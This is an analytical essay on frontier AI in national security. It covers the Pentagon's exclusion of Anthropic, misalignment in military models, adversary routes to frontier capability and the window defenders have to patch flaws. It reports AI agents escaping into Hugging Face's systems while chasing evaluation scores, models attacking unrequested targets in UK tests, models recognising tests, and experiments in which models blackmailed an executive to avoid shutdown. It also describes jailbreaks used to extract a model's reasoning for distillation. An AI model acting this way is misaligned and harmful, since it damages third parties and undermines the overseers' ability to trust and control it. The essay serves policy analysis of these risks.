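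Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March under two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It filed both cases on 9 March. In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military supply during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That war was with Iran, and the Pentagon was itself using Claude to support operations in it, according to CNBC reporting repeated in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

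The department's instructions to contractors kept changing. In April a memo from its chief information officer set a deadline of 29 September for removing all Anthropic software. It was almost identical to a memo from March, but omitted the description of the company as "an unacceptable supply chain risk". Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reported that on 9 July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to report every use of Anthropic products by 1 August and remove them all by 1 September. Even a willing firm would have found this difficult, because it may not know which of its software suppliers rely on Claude. Within a month contractors learned that they could ignore the instruction for now, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026).

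The National Security Agency, part of the same department, had meanwhile kept using Anthropic's Mythos model. Its senior officials argued that without Mythos it would be far harder to find and fix weaknesses in the Pentagon's own systems. A senior official who had recently left the government told the reporters that shutting it down would have been "unilateral disarmament".

Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that it had no articulable basis to believe Anthropic would sabotage its model. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery, and had conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin accepted that the department could choose any supplier, but held that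 it could not punish one for its views.

Four weeks later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, by two votes to one. The majority did not dispute that Anthropic meant well, but held that this law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists as evidence behind the ruling that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential military operation would breach its terms. The judges thought it reasonable to fear that people would die if the model refused to work during an operation. The dissenting judge,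 Karen LeCraft Henderson, read the statute as requiring malicious intent.

The refusals are poor evidence about military use. They appear to have happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model rather than the government version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve them. The disputed operation is better evidence because it shows how a contractual limit could affect a commander's plans.

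The Pentagon said in October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

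No decision on the request was public at the start of December 2026. The Pentagon may therefore exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' defence work, while the California ruling protects Anthropic's business elsewhere in government. It is less clear whether the NSA still uses Mythos. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said on 20 November that the department did not use Claude for "war activities", which does not rule out defensive work.

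For a security planner, the ban has done clearer harm than the limits did. The limits excluded two uses that the Pentagon said it did not want and, by the government's account, one potential operation. The ban threatened the NSA's search for flaws in the Pentagon's own networks, which is the use that the testing argument supports. Seventeen former national security officials made a similar point to the D.C. Circuit in October, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They added that no company can promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could lead to a designation.

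The Pentagon responds that it has other suppliers. In an article carried by ChinaTechNews, an anonymous official said the department had recently integrated a Gemini model within four days of its commercial release, but the article does not identify the version. Integrating Gemini 3.1 Pro took eight weeks.

### Who decides what is lawful

The government also has a reply that does not depend on how it treated Anthropic. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove the head of an AI company. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", as MeriTalk reported. Thayer (2026) makes a practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the administration. He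 argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of an essential system leaves commanders unsure what they can do with it. With four suppliers, a commander could face four sets of rules and might discover how they differ in the middle of an operation.

This is a good argument against giving suppliers a veto, but a supplier that declines to sell does not usually have one. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another company's model. Refusal is a veto only when nobody else sells a comparable product. NSA officials seem to have thought that Mythos had no comparable competitor in the summer of 2026, which makes the government's worry more reasonable for the newest models than for office assistants.

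The reply also concerns who should set limits, not whether to have them. Congress could write the restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. They would bind every supplier and every administration until Congress repealed them, and military planners would know them in advance. Someone who believes that elected officials should decide has no grounds to object. A standard of "any lawful use" gives the executive wide discretion wherever the law does not yet address what the technology can do.

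OpenAI has taken a position between the two. In a statement of principles on 8 July 2026, it said its contracts with the department do not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions. It said companies' role is to help inform such choices, "not make them alone", and it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

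If OpenAI describes its contracts accurately, the Pentagon has accepted limits from OpenAI on the same two subjects over which it expelled Anthropic. The wording may differ in important ways. For example, a ban on "directing" autonomous weapons might still allow a model to help design them. Michael complained in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which is broader than the two restrictions in the court record. Still, the difference in treatment suggests that the Pentagon objected less to the limits themselves than to Anthropic's public insistence on them. Lin reached much the same conclusion, finding that "trust" was the only factor unique to Anthropic in the government's case.

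### Models that exceed their orders

When the D.C. Circuit heard the case in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both later voted to let the Pentagon exclude Claude, but their concern applies equally to the models that replaced it. In March, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had described the general problem in *Off Target* (2026), which predicts that trust will replace capability as the main constraint on military AI.

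Its argument depends on a distinction between unreliable systems and misaligned ones. An unreliable system fails at the task it was meant to do. In 1991, a timing error in a Patriot missile battery let an Iraqi Scud through, and 28 American soldiers died. A misaligned system pursues the wrong objective, possibly very competently. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on obstacle courses where the goal was a coin that always lay at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went right, because it had learned a rule that matched the intended one only during training.

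Making a system more capable usually makes it more reliable, but it can also make misalignment worse. A targeting system that has learned to select the wrong targets will find more of them as it improves. Ordinary tests may miss the fault, because the right and wrong objectives produce the same behaviour until the situation changes. Situations change constantly in war, and the enemy tries to create the ones a system is least prepared for. Military models must also sometimes conceal and deceive under proper authority, and their developers have to stop that behaviour from spreading to unauthorised cases.

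A further difficulty is that frontier models can often tell when they are being tested. In some of Anthropic's evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved more. A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use than it appears. CNAS acknowledges that the most alarming behaviour, such as models blackmailing an executive to avoid a shutdown, came from contrived experiments, and that misconduct in systems in use had been milder.

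The escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems four months later was a real incident. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, investigated it and published its findings in August 2026. About 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, and METR thought their main aim was to understand how the evaluation was scored. That resembles the misalignment CNAS describes, in which a system pursues its score at the expense of the intended task, although human error also contributed to the escape.

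The attack ended on 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. A government in the same position could go a week without knowing that it had attacked someone.

Britain's AI Security Institute then measured a similar tendency in a fully simulated network. It gave OpenAI's models tasks and counted how often they completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside the assignment. GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). If those rates held in practice and each operation were independent, the chance of at least one such attack in ten operations would be about 97% with Astra and 48%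 with Sol.

The rates may well not hold in practice. The institute tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, and a model that recognised the simulation might have treated everything in it as a permitted target. The figures also count completed attacks, so part of the increase may reflect greater skill rather than a greater tendency to stray. That distinction matters little to the government running the model, because an agent that reaches a neutral country's hospital, or a rival's military network during a crisis, does the same damage either way, and the victim may not believe it was an accident.

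These results could support an argument for using older models. But newer models do not always behave worse. CNAS points out that some OpenAI and Anthropic releases became more capable and misbehaved less than the ones before them. Older models also make for weaker tests of a government's own defences. How far the evidence argues against frontier use depends on where the model has to work:

- A security team can attack a copy of its own network on an isolated range. The model needs no outside connection, so the government can contain it and still learn what it wants to know.
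- An office assistant can do useful work with few permissions and no ability to act on other systems.
- An agent in an offensive cyber operation has to reach foreign networks to do its job. Isolation is impossible, and the remaining protections are monitoring and human approval of each important step.

For the first two uses, the evidence supports testing and containing frontier models before deployment, not ruling them out. For offensive operations, it also gives a government good reason to require human approval before an agent acts, even if a rival does not, until independent tests show that the agent stays within its assignment. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons, which better models could eventually make unnecessary. The limit on surveillance would still be needed, because a perfectly reliable model would only make mass surveillance more effective.

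Containment has to be better than it was in July. CNAS recommends exercises in which security specialists act as a misaligned model, with the same access the model would have, and try to do harm without being stopped. These exercises test the barriers rather than the model, so they remain valid even if the model can recognise tests. CNAS also warns buyers against punishing developers whenever a model's written reasoning reveals misconduct, since developers might then train the model to hide it. It advises agencies to buy from at least two independent developers so that one company's model can check another's. The Pentagon still has several suppliers, but by excluding Anthropic it has given up one of the few whose models are good enough to do this checking.

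These checks take time, and CNAS itself calls the Pentagon's urgency appropriate. An adversary that skips them may field its agents sooner, but those agents can still be misaligned. Some may attack targets that their operators never chose, and a threat model has to allow for such attacks.

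## The case for keeping adversaries away from frontier models

The arguments so far assume that an adversary already has a frontier model. A third view is that a government should try to keep adversaries from getting one. If no adversary had such a model, the government would have less need to run one itself and less reason to loosen its own limits. An adversary can reach frontier capability by four routes, which need different barriers.

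| Route | What the adversary gets | Rough cost | What can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training its own model | A model that no outsider can monitor or switch off | About a billion dollars for a large training run | Export controls on chips and on the machines that make them |
| Distilling someone else's model | An imitation, strongest in the subjects it asked about | Hundreds of thousands of dollars in queries, plus training | Account checks, detection, hidden reasoning, sanctions |
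| Using a hosted service under a false identity | The model's answers, for as long as the account lasts | A few thousand dollars for one operation | Identity checks, monitoring, restricted release |
| Stealing the weights | The whole model, to run and alter at will | Up to $1 billion against a well-defended laboratory, far less against a careless one | Isolated networks, vetted staff, limits on outgoing data |

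### Training on advanced chips

Most public evidence on this route concerns China. The United States makes about fifty times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit whose presenter would accept slower AI development for the sake of safety. ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, is not allowed to sell them to China. China is also short of fast memory. Huawei, its leading chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips in 2026.

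The American lead in usable computing power is smaller, about sixteenfold, because Chinese companies also get American chips. They buy weaker ones legally, smuggle some of the stronger ones and rent many more in foreign data centres. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it.

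The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) both loosened and tightened its export controls in 2026. In January, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China. The conditions in the Federal Register cap a chip's shipments to China at half its shipments to American customers, and require buyers to keep unauthorised parties from using it remotely. The change made it possible to export the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off buying it to protect Chinese chipmakers. The AI companies instead bought more than a million graphics cards that fall just under the American limits.

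Stronger chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell series, need a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China, wherever the buyer is. On 19 November BIS extended the controls to chip rental, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides Chinese-owned companies with computing power above a set threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The rule also applies to companies from Russia, Iran and North Korea. If the servers in Malaysia held eight chips each, as such servers usually do, the four engineers had rented about 2,400 chips, more than three times the threshold.

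Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that, under the rule, BIS will presume an exporter knows about prohibited use if the data centre does not provide enough information on its customers. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American-owned buyers.

It is too early to know how well the licensing requirement works. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) reports that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, and that BIS will judge applications case by case. An earlier measure gives some reason for optimism. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. However,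 that figure covers only recorded imports, so it excludes any servers smuggled by other routes.

The threshold limits training better than it limits use. A 750-chip cluster is less than 1% the size of the 100,000-chip clusters that developers now use to train frontier models, but it has more than eleven times the 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends for running Kimi K3. Chip controls can therefore stop an adversary from training a frontier model or running a huge number of agents, and still leave it enough chips to run a few copies of a model it obtained another way.

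### Distilling a stronger model

On computing power alone, Chinese models should be about 13 months behind American ones, by an estimate that 80,000 Hours cites, which is roughly twice the lag it finds in tests. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that distillation closes about half the gap. *Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. When the teacher belongs to somebody else, it works like this:

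1. The student's developer opens accounts with the teacher's supplier, or buys access from a reseller.
2. It sends a large number of questions in the subjects where it wants the student to improve.
3. It records the answers and, if it can get it, the reasoning that led to them.
4. It discards bad answers. This is easy for computer code, because the developer can run it.
5. It trains the student to predict the teacher's text, one token at a time. The penalty for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher actually wrote. If training raises *p* from 0.1 to 0.8, the penalty falls from 2.3 to 0.2.
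6. It tests the student, finds what it still gets wrong and sends more questions.

An outsider learns less per question than the teacher's own developer could. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* explains that in the original 2015 method, the student learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities for the next token. If the teacher gives 60% to one word, 30% to another and 10% to a third, its developer can pass on all three numbers, whereas a customer sees only one word. Closed services have also stopped showing customers the model's full reasoning, from which a student could learn the method as well as the answer. Some distillers try to recover this reasoning with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. They may ask the model to imagine and narrate how it reached an answer it has already given.

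Querying a teacher model is cheap compared with training a frontier model from scratch. At Fable 5.2's list price of $40 per million tokens, ten billion tokens of answers would cost $400,000, and grey-market resellers charge a fraction of official prices. The student model's developer still has to pay for its own chips, engineers and training.

### The September advisory

The NSA, FBI and CISA published the fullest official account of distillation in an advisory on 8 September (NSA, 2026). They accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, over millions of exchanges, since at least late 2024. The agencies wrote that these campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement—of their AI development strategy", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The details below come from the CyberScoop article and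 SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| Company | Models it allegedly queried | What it allegedly sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, Gemini and GPT models, Grok 4 | Reasoning, legal work and agent skills, for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | 18 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-4o | Coding, mathematics and vision, for Kimi K2 and K3 |
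| Alibaba | Claude models, GPT-5 | Customer service and agent skills, for Qwen |
| MiniMax | Claude models, Claude Code, Gemini models | Capabilities for its M2 model |
| StepFun | Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, GPT-5 variants | Coding and agent skills, for Step 4 |
| Z.ai | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld notes that they presented this as an inference and gave no direct evidence that the state directed the campaigns. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang rejected the accusations and said they were intended to hold back the country's AI industry, while the six companies did not comment. A commentary from China's Fudan University treats the dispute as a sign that future American sanctions and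 export controls will target models and algorithms more directly.

The evidence of large-scale distillation is fairly strong. Several American developers reported it independently before the government did, although all of them compete with the companies they accuse. The claim that distillation is the "core" of Chinese development is harder to establish. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, noted in the spring that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular laboratory.

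Release dates also limit how much distillation can explain. DeepSeek's R1 came out in January 2025, before GPT-5 existed, so GPT-5 could have contributed only to later versions of DeepSeek's models. Claude Fable 5 was on sale for three days in June 2026 before a Commerce Department order took it offline until 1 July. Moonshot released Kimi K3 that same month, so it had at most a few weeks to learn from Fable. Distilling Fable could have improved the last stage of K3's training, but Moonshot must have built most of the model beforehand. Chinese developers also distil their own models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each subject and then merged their skills into DeepSeek-V4. Stopping these companies from distilling American models would slow them, probably by months, but they could still build their own.

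### What a distilled model lacks

The White House had been more cautious than the three agencies about what distillation achieves. In a memo of 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, also accused entities based mainly in China of industrial-scale distillation. But he conceded that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original", as quoted in Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models* (2026). They appear comparable only on some benchmarks, at a fraction of the cost.

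A planner should therefore not estimate an adversary's cyber capability from a distilled model's general test scores. In the July test on browser engines, the best open-weight model failed tasks on which the leading closed models often succeeded, which suggests the same caution. Kratsios also warned that distillers can leave out the original model's security protocols, so an attacker may get a model that is weaker but more convenient because it never refuses.

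Distillation spreads capabilities beyond the companies that do it. Most leading Chinese developers release their best models as open weights, and Just Security describes how other laboratories then absorb the extracted capabilities. Criminals and small hostile states also benefit, without opening an account with an American supplier. Researchers affiliated with the People's Liberation Army have studied how to distil without detection, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, and some of the literature proposes using distilled models for surveillance, military and cyber operations.

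Developers have trouble telling a distiller from a customer. In February Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account, which a busy programmer could match. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, compared the search to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack", Newsday reported. Suppose a supplier has ten million accounts, 24,000 of them fraudulent, and its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The detector would flag 21,600 fraudulent accounts and almost 100,000 legitimate ones.

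That error rate matters because the agencies recommend giving suspected distillers subtly worse answers without telling them. Secrecy makes sense against a real distiller, who would otherwise switch to another account. MiniMax reportedly redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. But an innocent company could get worse code and have no way to find out why.

A safer improvement would be for suppliers to compare accounts, since a campaign that spreads its questions over several services looks small to each of them. American developers have been slow to do this because they are unsure what antitrust law lets competitors share, so Just Security recommends official guidance. Just Security also argues that technical defences will never deter companies that gain so much at so little risk. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously backed a bill that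 would create a public list of distillers and authorise sanctions against them.

### Renting a model under a false name

An attacker can use a frontier model for one operation without copying it, either through a false account or through the grey-market resellers that Chinese companies call "transfer stations", which pass on requests and hide who sent them. Such access is temporary, and the developer can watch what the attacker does. However, any exploit the model has already written remains useful after the account closes.

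Detection based on volume works less well here than against distillation, because a hundred million tokens might be enough for an intrusion, whereas the distillers in the advisory took billions. The content of the requests gives a better clue, but a request to find flaws in a network looks the same whether it comes from an attacker or from the owner's security team. For the models with the strongest cyber skills, such as Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Cyber, developers therefore approve each customer before granting access. This is probably the most effective barrier on this route, but it also shuts out small utilities and foreign defenders that cannot get approval. A cruder version can shut out everyone, as happened in June when an American government order led Anthropic to switch off two models.

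### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets all of its capabilities and can train away its refusals. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research institute RAND, sets out five security levels that have become the standard vocabulary for defending against this. Security Level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, SL2 professional opportunists, SL3 criminal syndicates and malicious insiders, and SL4 the routine operations of leading state agencies. SL5 should stop those agencies even when the theft is a top priority.

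In March 2026, an industry task force published a first draft of what SL5 would require. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts who are years ahead of public knowledge and work for years with up to $1 billion and the infrastructure of a state. A large training run will cost about $1 billion by 2027, so a government that could afford to train a frontier model might reasonably spend as much on stealing one.

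Under the draft, developers would keep weights in "enclaves" on a network with no outside connection. The computers in an enclave would run only code that staff had tested and signed. Two people would have to approve critical operations, and the buildings would have to meet the rules for American facilities that handle secret intelligence.

The most distinctive measure is a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. It relies on a model's weights being far larger than its useful answers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. At an illustrative limit of 100 kilobytes per second, a thief would need about 324 days to copy them all, but the link could still carry roughly 25,000 tokens of text per second, at four bytes each. The limit would slow a theft even if every other protection failed, though it would also make it hard to train one model across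 several sites. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that staff might have to carry encrypted drives between sites.

Laboratories disclose little about how secure they are, and none appears to have published an independent rating. Security officials from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, which aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. That implies the leading laboratories had not reached SL5 in March 2026. Commercial hardware would have held them back anyway, because the draft calls for chips that protect a model even when an attacker controls the host computer, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host's processor for part of that protection. This evidence does not show whether any laboratory has reached SL3 or SL4.

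Companies cannot reach SL5 alone, because they lack a government's powers to vet staff and its intelligence on who is trying to steal from them. Gekker and colleagues recommend that agencies share classified threat information with them. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that the government has not been doing its part well (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). In November BIS also deleted an export control on the weights of the most advanced models, but it had never enforced that control, and a licence requirement would not have stopped theft.

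### Objections to relying on denial

Critics say that denial gains time but not safety. They are right, because better algorithms keep lowering the cost of matching an old frontier model and some capabilities will leak. Whether the delay justifies denial depends on what governments and companies do with it. Chip controls also limit how many agents an adversary can run at once, even after its models catch up in quality. That limit matters a great deal for the mass search for scientific breakthroughs that Generous and colleagues fear, but much less for breaking into a water utility.

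Nvidia has argued that withholding chips from China is counterproductive because it drives Chinese developers away from American technology. The company would profit from the sales it recommends, and Beijing's advice to avoid the H200 shows that China wants its own chip industry whether or not Washington sells. President Trump has defended selling all but the most advanced chips as "a good thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. That policy trades some of the American lead in computing power for revenue and perhaps influence.

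A more serious difficulty for planners is that leaks are hard to detect. Restricted Nvidia B300 chips recently turned up in a data centre used by China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. The rules themselves have also been unclear. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that overseas subsidiaries of Chinese firms may have been able to buy Blackwell chips without a licence for 18 months, though Trump administration officials dispute that any gap existed. BIS now says its rules have prohibited renting chips to Chinese companies abroad since 2023, but many in the industry had thought it was legal, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. When the government and its own exporters disagree about whether a route was open, the government can hardly be confident that nobody used it. Denying access can make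 the worst-case assumption less likely to be true, but planners will rarely have enough evidence to drop it.

A single successful theft could also undo years of work. If each of five laboratories had an independent 5% chance of having its model weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 23% in one year and 40% over two. One very secure laboratory therefore does little for national security if the others have models nearly as good and weaker defences. A theft may go unnoticed. OpenAI took a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, even though the agents were not trying to hide from a counter-intelligence service.

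A stolen model loses its advantage quickly while the frontier keeps moving. The lead changes hands about every seven weeks, so the thief would have a sub-frontier model within months unless it stole again. A model that can do AI research by itself is an exception, because the thief could use it to develop its successors. Thiergart and colleagues designed SL5 mainly for laboratories approaching that point. A laboratory that waits until its model can do such research will start too late, because secure buildings and chips with the right protections take years to design.

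## The case for hardening before adversaries catch up

Chip controls, account checks and secure laboratories may keep a frontier model from an adversary for some months. People who favour hardening accept that such barriers will not hold and care most about what defenders do in the meantime. Rosen and Covino, in *After Mythos*, consider it "only a matter of time" before America's adversaries match Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking skills. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives the rule of thumb that Chinese models will match today's best American models in about six months.

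OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* calls defenders' head start the "defender's window" and lists two advantages. Defenders can use frontier models while attackers are still using open-weight ones, and they can give an agent direct access to their own code, which outsiders usually have to probe without seeing. The second advantage doesn't apply to open-source software, because anyone can read the code. In *The Defender’s Window*, Brockman treats the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a preview of what a typical attacker will soon be able to do. OpenAI sells the models it urges defenders to use, so its claims of urgency need checking against how long repairs take.

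### The exposure window

The *exposure window* is the time during which an adversary can use a weakness that the defender has not yet repaired. Suppose a defender finds a flaw on the day a new frontier model becomes available, and the adversary gets a model that can find the same flaw some months later. Then

exposure window = repair time − capability lag,

or zero if the repair takes less time than the lag. Repair time here runs until the fix is installed on the machines that need it. Recent estimates of the lag mostly fall between four and seven months.

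| System | Illustrative repair time | Exposure with a 7-month lag | Exposure with a 4-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web browser | 1 month | None | None |
| Business server software | 6 months | None | 2 months |
| Industrial controller | 18 months | 11 months | 14 months |

These repair times are illustrative, not measured. Browser makers can send a fix to most users automatically, but a water utility may have to wait for a planned shutdown to patch a controller that runs its pumps.

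Repairing the controller a month sooner reduces its exposure by the same amount as export controls that lengthen the lag by a month. Neither helps the browser, which already has no exposure. A government with a limited budget should therefore spend it on the systems that take longest to repair. This holds even if the lag is much shorter. In June 2026 Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, said China was "months, if not now weeks" from matching American models, as The Cipher Brief reported. With a one-month lag, the controller would be exposed for 17 months and the browser would still have no exposure.

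This calculation assumes that the defender found the flaw first, on day one. If the maker of the server software started looking three months late, its exposure would rise from 0–2 months to 2–5 months. If an adversary already knew about the flaw, the lag would give no protection.

Publishing a fix also shortens the lag, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to see what changed, and they may not need a frontier model to do it. If the controller's maker published a patch in the second month and a utility installed it in the eighteenth, the utility could be exposed for 16 months, longer than the table suggests.

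### Ten weeks to repair PHP

PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, provided a real example in October 2026. The PHP Foundation had known about an underlying weakness since 2024, but nobody had found a practical way to attack it. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026), the security firm Calif began an audit with OpenAI's tools on 30 July and by 11 August had found a flaw that would let an attacker run code on a web server without a password. OpenAI, PHP's maintainers and several governments' cyber agencies then worked on the repair in secret. They released it on 21 October, a day early, because details had leaked.

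The repair took 71 days, well under four months. By that simple comparison, a site that updated immediately had no exposure to an adversary that depended on open-weight models. But the researchers had used GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, so an attacker with a false account might have found the same flaws that summer. Researchers at Wiz, a security firm owned by Google, found them independently with AI tools.

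The leak and the announcement ended whatever head start remained. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* (2026), which draws on reporting by *The Guardian* and *WIRED*, cites figures from Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites. Cloudflare recorded thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the first 45 minutes after it, and eventually millions. Amazon said attackers were exploiting the flaw broadly, while the PHP Foundation said it had seen no successful attack. Attempts are much easier to count than successes, so the extent of the damage is uncertain. A researcher at the security firm SentinelOne called the gap between a patch's release and its installation "the whole game" in CBS News' *What to know about the PHP bug affecting 70% of the world's websites*.

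Wiz's discovery suggests that somebody else would have looked for the flaw if defenders had not. Tom's Hardware objects that if people could not exploit the flaw without AI, it was harmless until defenders went looking. That would be a reason to leave such flaws alone only if nobody else were going to look.

### What the Five Eyes advised

The Five Eyes warning of 22 June 2026 came from the heads of the partners' cyber agencies. In NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), they expect frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and add: "The timeline is not years, it is months." The Cipher Brief read this as a forecast that the models would soon be broadly available. The agencies did say that AI lowers barriers for attackers, but they gave no date by which criminals would have frontier models. They asked leaders of organisations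 to take five practical steps:

1. Reduce the attack surface by limiting access and outside connections, and isolate systems that do not need to be exposed.
2. Speed up patching, with particular attention to operational systems that have long update cycles.
3. Deal with legacy systems that their makers no longer support, which the agencies call "strategic liabilities".
4. Strengthen identity and access controls, with strong authentication and regular reviews of who can reach what.
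5. Prepare for incidents by testing response plans and assuming that breaches will occur.

The agencies concede that their advice is not new. Faster patching shortens repair time. Isolation and better passwords block routes of attack that don't depend on software flaws, including those the attackers used against water utilities in July. Prepared staff limit the damage when other defences fail. The advice would therefore be sound even if the forecast were wrong. But the statement includes no funding or deadlines, and the organisations that most need the advice are often the least able to pay to follow it.

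### Executive Order 14409

President Trump had already signed an order on the same problem on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) has the NSA director designate "covered frontier models" based on the classified cyber benchmark. Agencies can share the benchmark results with developers, but outsiders cannot check them.

The government can examine a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners", such as banks and utilities chosen for early use. Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any mandatory licensing of models, though ten days later the Commerce Department used its export powers to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic. An earlier proposal had allowed 90 days, according to R&D World (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote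 Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) reports that Trump pulled an earlier version of the order over fears that it would hurt American competitiveness. Thirty days would be enough to repair the browser in the table, but would cover only a small part of the controller's 18 months.

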